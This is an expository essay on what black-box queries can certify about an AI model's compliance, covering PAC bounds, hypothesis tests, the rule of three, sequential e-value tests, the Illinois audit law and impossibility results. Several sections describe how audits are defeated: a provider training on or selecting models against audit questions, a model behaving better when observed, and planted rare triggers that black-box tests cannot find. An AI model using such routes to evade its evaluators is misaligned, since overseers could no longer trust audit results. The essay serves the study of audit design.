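# What queries can certify about a model's compliance: property testing, PAC auditing and their limits

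## What an audit by queries is, and what it is asked to show

In an audit by queries, an outside auditor checks an AI model using only the inputs they send it and the outputs it returns. The auditor wants to certify that the model follows a rule, which either the law imposes or the company that owns the model, the provider, has published. The theory behind such certificates comes from statistics and from the parts of computer science that study how to learn or test an unknown function. Most of it concerns classifiers, models that answer yes or no.

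The method predates its use on AI. In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan reported answering real job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. They found that résumés with White-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, a draft by the MIT computer scientists Cen and Alur, likens audits of AI models to this experiment. It adds that a model is easier to audit than a hiring department, since it can answer any number of applications cheaply and does not behave better when observed. The second advantage holds only if the provider gives auditors and users the same model.

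On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). California and New York already regulated developers of the largest models, but Illinois is the first state to make them hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

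The Illinois audit is much broader than a set of queries. Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duty to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Queries are useful when the framework contains a claim about the model itself, for instance that a safeguard stops it from helping to build a biological weapon, because an auditor who doubts the claim will want to test it. The clause on audits calls for "generally accepted auditing standards" but doesn't specify an error rate, a number of tests or a rule for what to conclude when there is little evidence, so the auditor has to supply them.

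### The terms

The model is a function f from the set X of possible inputs to the set Y of possible outputs. In a query, the auditor chooses an input x and sees the model's output. Black-box access means that the auditor can only make queries. Many models can return different outputs for the same input. For these, f(x) is a probability distribution over Y, and each query returns one draw from it.

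Two imaginary models will serve as examples. The first is a loan classifier. It takes an application listing the applicant's income, debts and group (A or B), and returns 1 (approve) or 0 (refuse). The rule is that it must treat the two groups alike. The second is a chatbot, which takes any text and returns more text. The rule is that it must never reveal a private person's home address.

A property is a feature of the model's input-output behaviour that the audit is about. For the loan classifier a natural choice is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the two groups in how often they get a loan:

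gap(f) = | Pr[f(x) = 1 given group A] − Pr[f(x) = 1 given group B] |

For the chatbot, it is the violation rate, the probability that the model breaks the rule on a randomly drawn input. The compliance rate is one minus the violation rate. A person or model, called the judge, also has to decide whether a given answer reveals an address. The loan classifier needs no judge because an output such as 1 requires no interpretation.

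Both probabilities depend on a distribution D over the inputs. A chatbot might leak an address once in a million ordinary customer questions but once in fifty questions from people trying to extract one, so its violation rate is undefined until someone specifies which questions count and how often each kind occurs. The auditor's inputs come from the audit distribution and the users' inputs from the deployment distribution, and the two may differ.

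Two numbers describe the accuracy of an audit's answer: ε, the error the auditor will tolerate, and δ, the probability of a larger error. An auditor who reports a violation rate of 3 percent with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 claims that the true rate lies between 2 and 4 percent, and that the procedure used to reach this claim gives a wrong answer at most one time in twenty. This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The probability δ comes from the random choice of queries, because an auditor can by chance draw a thousand harmless questions from a distribution that contains many harmful ones.

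Turning a rule into a testable property requires choosing an interpretation. "Treat the two groups alike" could mean equal approval rates, or it could mean that two applicants with the same finances get the same answer whatever their group, and a classifier can pass on one reading and fail on the other. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) argues that an auditor who translates an unclear legal term into a test imposes an interpretation of it, and that audits are likely to work best where the law defines the illegal situation simply and explicitly. Statistics can help only after the property is chosen, so even a very precise estimate is of little use if the property is the wrong one.

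Auditors settle for queries partly because providers treat their data and their models' internals as trade secrets. In the final version of *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (October 2024), Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access, and they offer a way to decide how much more an audit needs. Their draft compares black-box access to a crash test, which shows how the whole car behaves without examining each part. Access to the training data alone would leave more doubt, since the same data can yield models that behave quite differently. But queries don't reveal what the developer intended or how to repair a fault. Cen and Alur also note that enough queries would in theory let an auditor reconstruct the model. A cap on the number of queries may therefore be appropriate, even when each one costs almost nothing.

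### Four tasks

"Certify that the model keeps the rule" can mean at least four different tasks, and how much queries can achieve varies greatly among them.

The auditor may want to estimate a rate, such as how often the chatbot leaks an address, or the size of the gap between the groups. The answer is a number with an error margin ε and a failure probability δ.

Often it is enough to know whether the number is above or below a limit. If the rule allows a gap of at most 10 percentage points, the auditor has to test whether the true gap exceeds 10. This is easy when the true gap is 1 or 40, and very hard when it is 9.9.

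The chatbot's rule uses the word "never", so it covers every possible input, and even a violation rate of one in a billion breaks it. No finite number of queries can prove that a model follows such a universal rule if the auditor assumes nothing about the model.

An auditor who only needs to find one violation doesn't need a distribution or a random sample, and can use any trick to make the chatbot leak an address. One leak disproves the claim that it never leaks them, provided the judge is right that it is a violation. A failed search is much harder to interpret, because the model may be compliant, or the auditor may just not have thought of a prompt that would make it fail.

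Providers tend to word their published rules in terms of the third task, while audits usually produce evidence for the first or the second. Cen and Alur's general definition of compliance covers both kinds of rule, since it allows either an average over inputs (the gap between groups) or a maximum over inputs (the most toxic output the model ever gives). This shared notation is convenient, but the two kinds of rule are not equally testable.

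### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for choosing between two statements using limited data. The auditor keeps one statement, the null hypothesis, unless there is strong evidence for the other, the alternative hypothesis. Cen and Alur express the requirement as a number g(f), defined so that the model complies exactly when g(f) ≤ 0. For the loan classifier with a limit of 10 points, g(f) is the demographic parity gap minus 0.10.

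A null hypothesis works much like a legal presumption, which stands until the party that bears the burden of proof overturns it. So whoever picks the null hypothesis also decides who has to prove what. *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, Cen and Alur's slides for a talk on their paper, compares a test whose null hypothesis is "compliant" with one whose null hypothesis is "non-compliant".

Suppose the auditor of the loan classifier draws 500 applicants at random from each group. The classifier approves 300 from group A (60 percent) and 265 from group B (53 percent), so the observed gap is 7 points, against a limit of 10. With samples of this size, the observed gap will by chance be more than about 5 points above the true gap roughly one time in twenty, and more than 5 points below it equally often. Suppose also that the auditor accepts a one-in-twenty risk of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis.

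If the law presumes compliance, the auditor must show that the true gap is above 10, which requires an observed gap above about 15. The observed gap is 7, so the verdict is "compliant". If the law presumes non-compliance, someone must show that the true gap is at most 10, which requires an observed gap below about 5. A gap of 7 is too large, so the verdict on the same thousand applications is "non-compliant".

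| Observed gap | Verdict if presumed compliant | Verdict if presumed non-compliant |
|---|---|---|
| below about 5 points | compliant | compliant |
| about 5 to 15 points | compliant | non-compliant |
| above about 15 points | non-compliant | non-compliant |

In the middle row, the result depends on the presumption rather than the data. More queries narrow the range in that row. With 5,000 applicants from each group, it would run from about 8.4 to 11.6 points, so an observed gap of 7 would pass under either presumption.

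The two tests also protect different people. A test that presumes compliance caps the risk of condemning a provider that obeys the rule at one in twenty, while a test that presumes non-compliance puts the same cap on the risk of clearing a provider that breaks it. The opposite error can be far more common in each case. A classifier with a true gap of 15 points, 1.5 times the limit, passes the first test about half the time, and one with a true gap of 5 points fails the second about half the time. Statisticians call the chance of correctly rejecting a false null hypothesis the true positive rate (or power), and look for the decision rule that makes it as high as possible for a given tolerance.

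So only the second test seems to certify compliance. In the first test, "compliant" means only that the auditor did not prove noncompliance, and an auditor who sent just ten queries would nearly always report it. Cen and Alur point out that a provider has no reason to help the auditor gather evidence where the law presumes compliance and does not compel disclosure, but wants the auditor to have plenty where the law presumes noncompliance. They do not argue for one presumption everywhere. Presuming noncompliance has a real drawback, since a provider that obeys the rule but cannot pay for a large audit may fail for lack of data.

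The choice of presumption is starker for the chatbot. If the auditor presumes that it never leaks an address, one leak is enough to overturn the presumption. If the auditor presumes that it sometimes does, the provider has to prove otherwise, and no finite number of answers without a leak can do that. A workable audit therefore has to set a limit on the violation rate instead of requiring that violations never happen, and somebody has to justify that limit.

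The parallel with the law has limits. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* notes that courts separate the admissibility of evidence from its value, so a judge may admit a statistical finding and then give it little weight. Auditors also rarely check just one rule once, a difficulty that Cen and Alur acknowledge. If a provider sits exactly at the limit on 20 separate rules, and each is tested on fresh data with a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly failing the provider, it has about a 64 percent chance of failing at least one test by bad luck. Statisticians can correct for this with more queries or weaker tests, but the auditor must plan the correction before looking at the results.

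### What the auditor assumes about the model

A hypothesis test needs assumptions about how the evidence arises. Cen and Alur name two, one about the distribution the inputs come from and one about the model class, which is the set of functions the audited model belongs to. Their example of a model class is all linear classifiers.

Knowing which class a classifier belongs to can let an auditor infer decisions it hasn't queried. Suppose a loan classifier looks only at income and debt, so that each applicant is a point in the plane. A linear classifier draws a straight line and approves everyone on one side of it. If the auditor knows that the classifier is linear, and it approves three applicants who form a triangle, then it must also approve every applicant inside the triangle, because no line can cut off an inner point without also cutting off a corner. Without the assumption of linearity,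 the three queries settle only those three cases, since the classifier could refuse everyone else in the triangle and still give the same three answers.

The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures how much freedom a class leaves. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, three points at the corners of a triangle can be approved or refused in eight ways, and a straight line can produce all eight because it has to cut off at most one corner. Four points can be labelled in sixteen ways, and a line can never produce all of them. If the points form a four-sided figure, no line can approve two opposite corners and refuse the other two, because the segment joining the approved pair crosses the segment joining the refused pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can approve it alone.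 Four points in a row fail too. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore three.

When the class of possible models has a low VC dimension, the auditor can predict fairly well from past answers how the model will treat untested inputs. A class that contains every function on infinitely many inputs has an infinite VC dimension, and past answers then do not constrain the answer to any new query. Cen and Alur describe the resulting trade-off, in which the auditor's assumptions must be broad enough to include the true model and narrow enough to support a conclusion. An auditor who wrongly assumes a linear classifier will still reach a verdict, and nothing in it will reveal the mistake. A provider can help by disclosing what kind of model it runs, which gives the auditor grounds for assuming a narrower class. Some audits do not require the auditor to assume a class. For example, an auditor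 can estimate the gap between groups A and B by drawing applicants at random and counting the outcomes in each group.

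## Estimating a compliance rate from random queries

The simplest audit draws n inputs at random from the audit distribution, sends each one to the model once, and counts the violations. The auditor uses the share of answers that break the rule, p̂, to estimate the true violation rate, p. The draws must be independent, and neither the distribution nor the model may change during the audit. Each answer then has probability p of being a violation, independently of the others. If the model can answer the same question in different ways, p averages over both the choice of question and the randomness of the answer, so one answer per question is enough.

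Hoeffding's inequality limits how often p̂ can stray far from p. Let Z be 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean answer, and pick any λ > 0. If p̂ exceeds p by ε or more, then e raised to the power λ·Σ(Z − p) is at least e^(λnε). A positive quantity with mean m reaches t with probability at most m/t, and since the draws are independent, the mean here is the nth power of the mean of e^(λ(Z − p)). For a variable that is always 0 or 1, that last mean is at most e^(λ²/8). The probability of an overestimate by ε is therefore at most e^(n(λ²/8 − λε)), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Underestimates obey the same limit, so

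Pr[ |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the number of queries that is enough for a PAC guarantee:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At δ = 0.05 this comes to 738 queries for ε = 0.05 and 18,445 for ε = 0.01. Halving ε quadruples n, but cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 at ε = 0.05 only raises n from 738 to 1,521. An auditor who tests k rules at once replaces δ with δ/k.

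For the loan classifier, the auditor needs to estimate the difference between two rates. By the same argument, this requires ln(2/δ)/ε² applicants from each group, or 1,476 per group to estimate the gap to within 5 points. That is more than the 500 per group in the earlier example because Hoeffding's inequality is a worst-case bound and here covers errors in both directions. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) uses this kind of sampling as the baseline that more selective query methods have to improve on.

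A better analysis of the same random answers would not help much. An observed error rate p̂ has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n) (Hsu, 2023, *Some uses of the binomial distribution*). If two models have violation rates of 50 and 52 percent, their expected counts after 100 queries are 50 and 52, but each count typically varies by about 5 in either direction, so the results overlap almost completely. The difference between the expected counts grows in proportion to n and the random variation only in proportion to √n, and the two are equal at 625 queries. For two such rates that differ by 2ε, this happens at n = 1/(16ε²). Estimating a rate with error below ε requires telling such a pair apart, so the number of queries must in general be of order 1/ε², whatever the formula for the estimate. Only extra knowledge about the model, or a choice of queries that exploits it, can reduce this number.

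### Rare violations

An error of one percentage point is far too coarse for the chatbot. If it gives 10 million answers a day, one point is 100,000 answers. An auditor checking for a rare violation usually has a long run of answers with no violations, which requires a different calculation.

If the violation rate is p, then n independent answers are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If this probability is at most δ, an auditor who sees n clean answers can rule out a violation rate of p or higher with confidence 1 − δ. For small p, this requires roughly n ≥ ln(1/δ)/p. At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so n clean answers rule out rates of 3/n or higher with 95% confidence. Medical statisticians call this the "rule of three".

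| Clean answers, with no violation | Violation rate below (95% confidence) | Violations a day this still allows, at 10 million answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 3 million | one in a million | 10 |

The last column is an upper bound, so the true number may be zero. To bring the bound below one violation a day, the auditor needs three times as many clean answers as the chatbot gives in a day, or 30 million in this example.

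Public test suites are near the top of this table. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the calculation to eight of them. If a model passes all 520 adversarial prompts in AdvBench, a widely used suite, the result supports a violation rate below 0.57 percent. A model that violates the rule once in a thousand answers would pass all 520 about 59 percent of the time. The same model would pass the largest of the eight suites, which has 2,100 prompts, 12 percent of the time. A model that violates the rule once in ten thousand answers would pass that suite 81 percent of the time. The rates of one in a thousand and one in ten thousand are assumptions, since few developers publish measured rates, but the arithmetic holds for any suite of the same size whose prompts act as independent draws.

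No analysis of the clean answers can improve on the bound. Until its first leak, a chatbot that leaks addresses at rate p looks the same to the auditor as one that never leaks. An auditor who certifies the leak-free chatbot after n clean answers will therefore also certify the leaky one if it gets through n queries without a leak, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. Keeping this probability below δ takes exactly the n given above, which is of order 1/p.

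A low rate can also hide how many requests can produce a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave one answer to each request, always choosing the likeliest next word, it answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The 74 percent figure measures how many requests can produce harm when someone keeps asking, so it is not a better estimate of the 1.6 percent. Even a request that produces harm in only one of every 10,000 answers on average has a 63 percent chance of being counted. An auditor who has bounded the average over all answers therefore still has no bound on the share of requests that can produce harm under repeated asking.

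A compliance finding should also state that it applies only to the audit distribution. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes software that uses language models to turn plain descriptions into a formal engineering language. The paper reports no failures in 604 cases and puts the failure rate below about 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for cases drawn from the mixture of prompts and four models that it evaluated.

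The chance that the model complies also depends on what the auditor believed beforehand, so 95 percent confidence does not mean a 95 percent chance of compliance. Kaur works this out for an auditor who is undecided between violation rates of 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent. By Kaur's formula, 3,000 clean answers shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of only about 4.5. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds should shift by a factor of 100, which takes 9,204 clean answers. Choosing the number of queries this way seems better than adopting 95 percent by habit, but somebody has to put a figure on the harm from each mistake.

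### When the auditor finds a few violations

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when violations are rare. After 3,000 answers with no violations, its one-sided form puts the violation rate below 2.2 percent, while the zero-failure calculation puts it below 0.1 percent. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it allows for as much variation in p̂ as there would be at rates near one half, even when p is close to zero and p̂ varies little.

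The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, avoids this waste at any count. The number of violations k follows a binomial distribution, and a computer can calculate its probabilities for any p. The upper limit is the largest p at which k or fewer violations have probability at least δ, and the lower limit is the smallest p at which k or more violations have probability at least δ. An auditor who wants both limits uses δ/2 for each. With k = 0, the upper limit solves (1 − p)^n = δ, so the zero-failure bound is a special case.

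*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) compares Hoeffding's inequality with the exact interval on a classifier that made 38 errors in 100 test cases. At 90 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of 26 to 50 percent, and the exact interval is 30 to 47 percent. The difference grows as violations get rarer. By the exact method, one violation in 3,000 answers gives a one-sided upper limit of about 0.16 percent at 95 percent confidence, and three violations give about 0.26 percent. To support a claim of "below 0.1 percent", the auditor must plan in advance for about 4,700 queries to allow for one violation, or about 6,300 to allow for two.

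Many people instead take the shortcut of treating p̂ as normally distributed and use an interval of two standard deviations on either side of it. Langford objects that this fails for violation rates near zero, which is where a good model should be. If the sample contains no violations, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, and ten clean answers would seem to prove that the violation rate is zero.

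The exact interval's lower limit stays at zero until the first violation appears, and the limits then jump, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates with samples of harmful outputs. A sample with no violations is therefore no evidence against a provider that the law presumes compliant.

### Why the size of the model does not matter

None of the formulas so far depends on the model's size or VC dimension. With 738 queries, an auditor can measure the violation rate to within 5 percentage points, whether the model is a chatbot with a trillion parameters or a loan classifier with three. Langford's bounds hold for every distribution and every fixed classifier, without reference to a class of classifiers.

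An auditor does not need more data when the model comes from a larger class of functions, as measured by the VC dimension, because the auditor measures one function that somebody else has already picked. A developer does need more, because training uses the data to pick one function out of a huge number, and a larger class gives more chances for a bad function to do well on those data by luck. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, note that the buyer of an untrusted classifier can easily check it, using one query per labelled example. They also show that finding out whether some slight change to an input would alter the answer may take many more queries.

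The audit's guarantee holds only if the model is fixed before the auditor draws the questions. Suppose the provider has the audit's 3,000 questions and 1,000 candidate versions of the chatbot, each of which leaks an address in 0.2 percent of answers. Each version has about a 1 in 400 chance of answering all 3,000 questions without a leak. If the versions fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one does so is over 90 percent. The provider submits that version, and the auditor certifies a leak rate below 0.1 percent when the true rate is 0.2 percent.

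An auditor who knew about the 1,000 candidates could correct for them by testing each at δ/1,000 instead of δ, which would raise the requirement from 3,000 clean answers to about 9,900. Langford's version of this correction adds the logarithm of the number of candidates to ln(1/δ), so the requirement again depends on the size of the class. But if the provider trains the model directly on the audit questions, it is choosing from so many functions that the corrected bound becomes useless. The model could have memorised clean answers to the 3,000 audit questions and leak addresses on all other questions.

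Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, points out that calling data a test set does not make it one. His example is a developer who tests one method, dislikes the result, tries another on the same test set and keeps it because it scored better. The second score is too optimistic, even though no training algorithm touched the test data. A provider that fails an audit, repairs the model and retakes the audit on the same questions is in much the same position, as is one that faces last year's questions in an annual audit of the kind Illinois will require. The remedy is to draw fresh questions after the provider has committed to a model.

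### Stopping when the result looks good

The guarantees above also assume that the auditor fixed n in advance. An auditor might instead recalculate the exact upper limit after every answer and stop as soon as it falls below 0.1 percent. This happens at about 3,000 queries if there are no violations, 4,700 if there is one, 6,300 if there are two and 7,750 if there are three. A model whose true rate is exactly 0.1 percent meets at least one of these conditions about 11 percent of the time, more than double the 5 percent that the auditor would report. An auditor who keeps querying indefinitely will eventually certify this model. Discarding the record and restarting after each violation is even worse, because the model takes only about 19,000 queries on average to produce a run of 3,000 clean answers.

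Each interval is right 95 percent of the time at its own n, but checking many intervals gives the model more chances to pass by luck. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes the same loss of guarantees for any continuously monitored deployed system. A sequential test avoids this problem because its error limit holds whenever the auditor stops.

One such test works like a series of bets. The null hypothesis is that the violation rate is at least 0.1 percent, and the auditor bets against it, starting with a stake of 1. Before the audit the auditor also picks a lower rate to bet on, say 0.01 percent. Each answer then multiplies the stake by its probability under the lower rate divided by its probability under the null:

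- after a clean answer, by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009
- after a violation, by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1

If the true rate is exactly 0.1 percent, the average multiplier is 0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, the auditor loses on average. Statisticians call such a multiplier an e-value, which *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) defines as a non-negative random quantity whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. Ville's inequality implies that, under the null hypothesis, the chance that the stake ever passes 1/δ is at most δ, however long the game lasts. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every answer and certify the model once the stake passes 20, with at most a one-in-twenty risk of error.

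The flexibility requires few extra answers. With no violations, the stake passes 20 after 3,327 answers, against 2,995 for the fixed plan, and each violation adds about 2,560 more. The choice of the lower rate affects only the speed of the test, but a poor choice can make it much slower. A model with a true rate of 0.05 percent complies with the limit, but if the auditor bets on 0.01 percent, the stake tends to shrink and the audit may never end in a certificate.

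*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that a test of this form, which is older than the term "e-value", is Wald's sequential probability ratio test without the boundary for accepting the null hypothesis. An auditor who wants an estimate as well as a verdict can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, all contain the true rate. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to a single prompt, drawing answers until the interval for the violation rate lies entirely above or below the permitted level. This can take an extremely large number of answers if the true rate is very close to that level.

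## Why no finite set of queries proves that a rule always holds

More random queries bring the upper limit on the chatbot's leak rate closer to zero but never to zero, so they cannot prove that the chatbot never leaks, as the rule requires. Choosing the queries more carefully does not solve the problem.

### One hidden violation

Suppose the chatbot accepts N different inputs and a compliant version, f, answers all of them without leaking an address. A second version, g, gives the same answers as f except on one input z, chosen uniformly at random from the N, where it leaks an address.

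The auditor can query either f or g but doesn't know which. Each query may depend on earlier answers and on coin flips, which the auditor can make before starting. Once the flips are fixed, an audit of f always produces the same list of queries, x₁ to x_m. An audit of g also starts with x₁. Unless x₁ is z, it gets the same answer and continues to x₂, and so on down the list. The two audits differ only if z is on the list. The list has at most m different inputs, and z was chosen at random, independently of the list, so the probability that z is on it is at most m/N.

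Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help the auditor. Until the auditor queries z, the input that violates the rule, those answers only rule out the inputs already tried.

A useful audit must certify the compliant f with probability at least 1 − δ. The same audit then certifies g with probability at least 1 − δ − m/N. Keeping this second probability down to δ requires m ≥ (1 − 2δ)N, which at δ = 0.05 is 90 percent of all possible inputs. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that a deterministic auditor that must never be wrong has to query every input, because after fewer than N clean answers the model could still leak on an input the auditor has not queried.

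For a chatbot, N is enormous. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a typical vocabulary has around 100,000 of them. The number of prompts 20 tokens long (roughly 15 English words) is therefore (10^5)^20 = 10^100. An auditor sending a billion queries a second for ten billion years would send about 3 × 10^26, and would find z with probability at most 3 in 10^74. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^50 made sense, there would still be 10^50 sensible prompts.

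When a model's answers are random, even sending every possible input once can't prove that the rule always holds. If g leaks at z in only one reply out of a million, the auditor would probably still miss the leak.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, extends the argument to whole conversations. He proves that if two models behave identically in every conversation an evaluation can reach and differently elsewhere, no test based on that evaluation can tell them apart. The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, so it is close to a restatement of the argument above. Santos-Grueiro calls it a conditional result, not a universal impossibility, and notes that behavioural tests can still find violations.

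### When the deployment distribution is unknown

One violation among 10^100 equally likely inputs adds almost nothing to the violation rate, so an auditor might report a bound on that rate instead of trying to prove that violations never occur. The auditor can establish such a bound if and only if they can draw inputs from the deployment distribution.

Suppose the deployment distribution can be anything, including one that puts all its weight on z, so that every user sends that prompt. Then g leaks an address every time, and its violation rate is 100 percent while that of f is zero. The auditor still gets identical clean answers from both unless one of the m queries hits z. Clean answers alone therefore give no useful bound on the rate, because an upper limit that is valid with 95 percent confidence for every deployment distribution must be 100 percent in at least a fraction 0.95 − m/N of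 the audits of f.

The rule of three avoids this problem because it bounds the violation rate only for the distribution the auditor samples. If all users sent z, an auditor sampling their prompts would find the leak on the first query.

A distribution concentrated on one input is an extreme case, but a milder version is plausible. Suppose someone finds a prompt that makes the chatbot leak addresses and posts it on a forum, and thousands of people paste it in. That exact string now has a lot of weight in the deployment distribution, though it had almost none in the audit distribution.

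Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, prove a more general version of this limit for comparing an original system with an altered one. For each input, they take the total variation distance between the two systems' outputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the systems give to any set of outputs. They call the average of this distance over the audit distribution the shift. With n independent queries, any test's probability of flagging the altered system is at most n × shift higher than its probability of flagging the original. When the answer to one of N equally likely inputs changes, the shift is 1/N, so the limit is n/N, as before. If the shift is zero, more queries don't help, and neither does a more capable judge, since it has only the same outputs to work from.

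The theorem also shows that if the shift is some ε above zero, on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² queries are enough to tell the two systems apart. But it only guarantees that a suitable test exists for each given pair of systems, and an auditor looking for an unknown alteration has just one system and no description of the other.

### Refuting is easier than proving

One leak is enough to refute "never", while each clean answer rules out a violation at one input and leaves all the others open.

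Whether queries can prove or refute a claim depends on its wording. The opposite of "The chatbot never leaks an address" is "The chatbot can be made to leak an address", which one example proves and no number of failed attempts refutes. Some rules are hard to prove or refute. "On every input, the chatbot leaks with probability at most one in a thousand" permits occasional leaks, so refuting it requires sending the same prompt many times. "The chatbot eventually answers every request" is even harder to refute, because a request still unanswered after an hour may be answered a minute later. Adding a deadline fixes that. Regulators who want queries to expose violations should write rules that a single output can break.

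The provider can also easily make a refutation obsolete by blocking the offending prompt. The repaired chatbot is a new model, and the auditor has proved nothing about it.

A provider could reasonably object that trained models don't usually behave like g, which is perfect except on one random string, and that no user would ever stumble on that string if one did. The number that makes z impossible to find, 10^100, also makes it harmless when users type at random. But the objection fails if somebody knows z, for instance because a developer or an attacker planted it as a password. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives bounds for models with rare triggers, and it similarly cautions that its results concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers. The hidden-violation argument therefore doesn't estimate how often audited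 models break their rules. It shows only that clean answers can't prove a universal rule without some further assumption.

### Assumptions that defeat the argument

The version space is the set of models in the assumed class that agree with every answer so far. The answers prove a universal rule exactly when every model in the version space obeys it. If the auditor assumes nothing about the model, the version space always contains a copy of it that differs only by breaking the rule at some input not yet queried. An assumption helps if it excludes these copies.

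**A small input space.** Suppose the loan classifier distinguishes 1,000 levels of income, 1,000 levels of debt and two groups. It then has 2 million possible inputs, and an auditor can query them all. This proves the rule outright, provided that the classifier gives each applicant a fixed answer and stays the same throughout the audit. Querying only some of the inputs gives much less. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* also states the exact probability that B different inputs, chosen at random, miss all w violations:

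C(N − w, B) / C(N, B)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An auditor who queries 200,000 of the 2 million inputs misses a lone violation 90 percent of the time and misses all of 20 violations about 12 percent of the time.

**A known model class.** Suppose the auditor knows that the classifier looks only at income and approves everyone at or above some cut-off. The rule is that it must never refuse an applicant who earns $50,000 or more. If the classifier approves an applicant who earns exactly $50,000, the cut-off is no higher than that, so this one query proves that the rule holds for every applicant. Queries prove far less when the model class is richer. Yan and Zhang describe a class that can label 2n applicants in group A in every possible way. An auditor who has queried n of them knows nothing about the rest, whose answers can still move the gap between the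 groups by up to 50 percentage points.

**Smoothness.** Suppose the lender's model quotes an interest rate based on income and debt, each scaled from 0 to 1. The rule caps the rate at 20 percent. The auditor also knows that changing either number by 0.01 moves the rate by at most 0.05 points. The auditor divides the square of possible applicants into 100 cells with sides of 0.1 and queries the centre of each. Every applicant is within 0.05 of the nearest centre on both numbers, so their rate is within 0.5 points of the rate quoted there. If all 100 quotes are at most 19.5 percent, the rule holds for everyone. With 20 numbers per applicant instead of two, the same grid would have 10^20 cells. The method also needs a numerical output, because "approve" alone does not show how close the applicant came to a refusal.

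Assuming a fixed, known distribution restores the rule-of-three bound on the violation rate. It still doesn't prove that the model never breaks the rule, because violations can occur where the distribution puts little or no weight. Relying on the bound therefore means accepting "nearly compliant" in place of "compliant", as property testing does from the outset.

### Can the data refute an assumed model class?

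Answers with no violations cannot confirm that the audited model belongs to the assumed class, since a model outside the class may have given the same answers. The auditor may be able to tell from other answers that the model does not belong. For example, a classifier is not linear if it approves three applicants whose data points form a triangle but refuses a fourth whose point lies inside it. For richer classes, it can be practically impossible to rule out membership this way.

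Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, study this problem for data in general. Each data point is an input-output pair drawn independently from an unknown distribution P. A model's risk is its average error under P, and the risk of a class is the lowest risk of any model in it. The statistician wants to use n data points to compute a lower bound on the class risk that is valid with probability at least 1 − α for every P. A bound above zero would show that every model in the class is wrong.

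Their theorem implies that if the class can fit N random data points perfectly, then

Pr[lower bound > 0] ≤ α + n²/(2N)

A procedure can achieve the α term without using the data, by declaring the class wrong at random with probability α. With n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and a class that can fit 100 million points, the second term is 0.005, so a valid procedure rejects the class at most 5.5 percent of the time, even if every model in it is badly wrong.

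Like the hidden-violation argument, the proof constructs a second scenario that yields the same data. We draw N points from P and treat them as the entire population. The class fits all N points, so its risk on this population is zero, and a valid lower bound computed from n random draws from these points must be zero with probability at least 1 − α. The chance that the draws repeat a point is at most n²/(2N), and if they don't, they have the same distribution as n fresh draws from P.

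At the other extreme, a class that cannot fit the n points can always be rejected, because α times its smallest average error on the data is a valid lower bound. When the capacity N is between n and about n², the answer depends on the class. Functions that take at most m different values can be rejected even when m is of order n², because two of the n inputs will probably get the same predicted value, and if their true outputs differ, at least one prediction must be wrong. Linear functions of d variables become essentially impossible to reject, under a wide range of distributions, once d is much larger than n.

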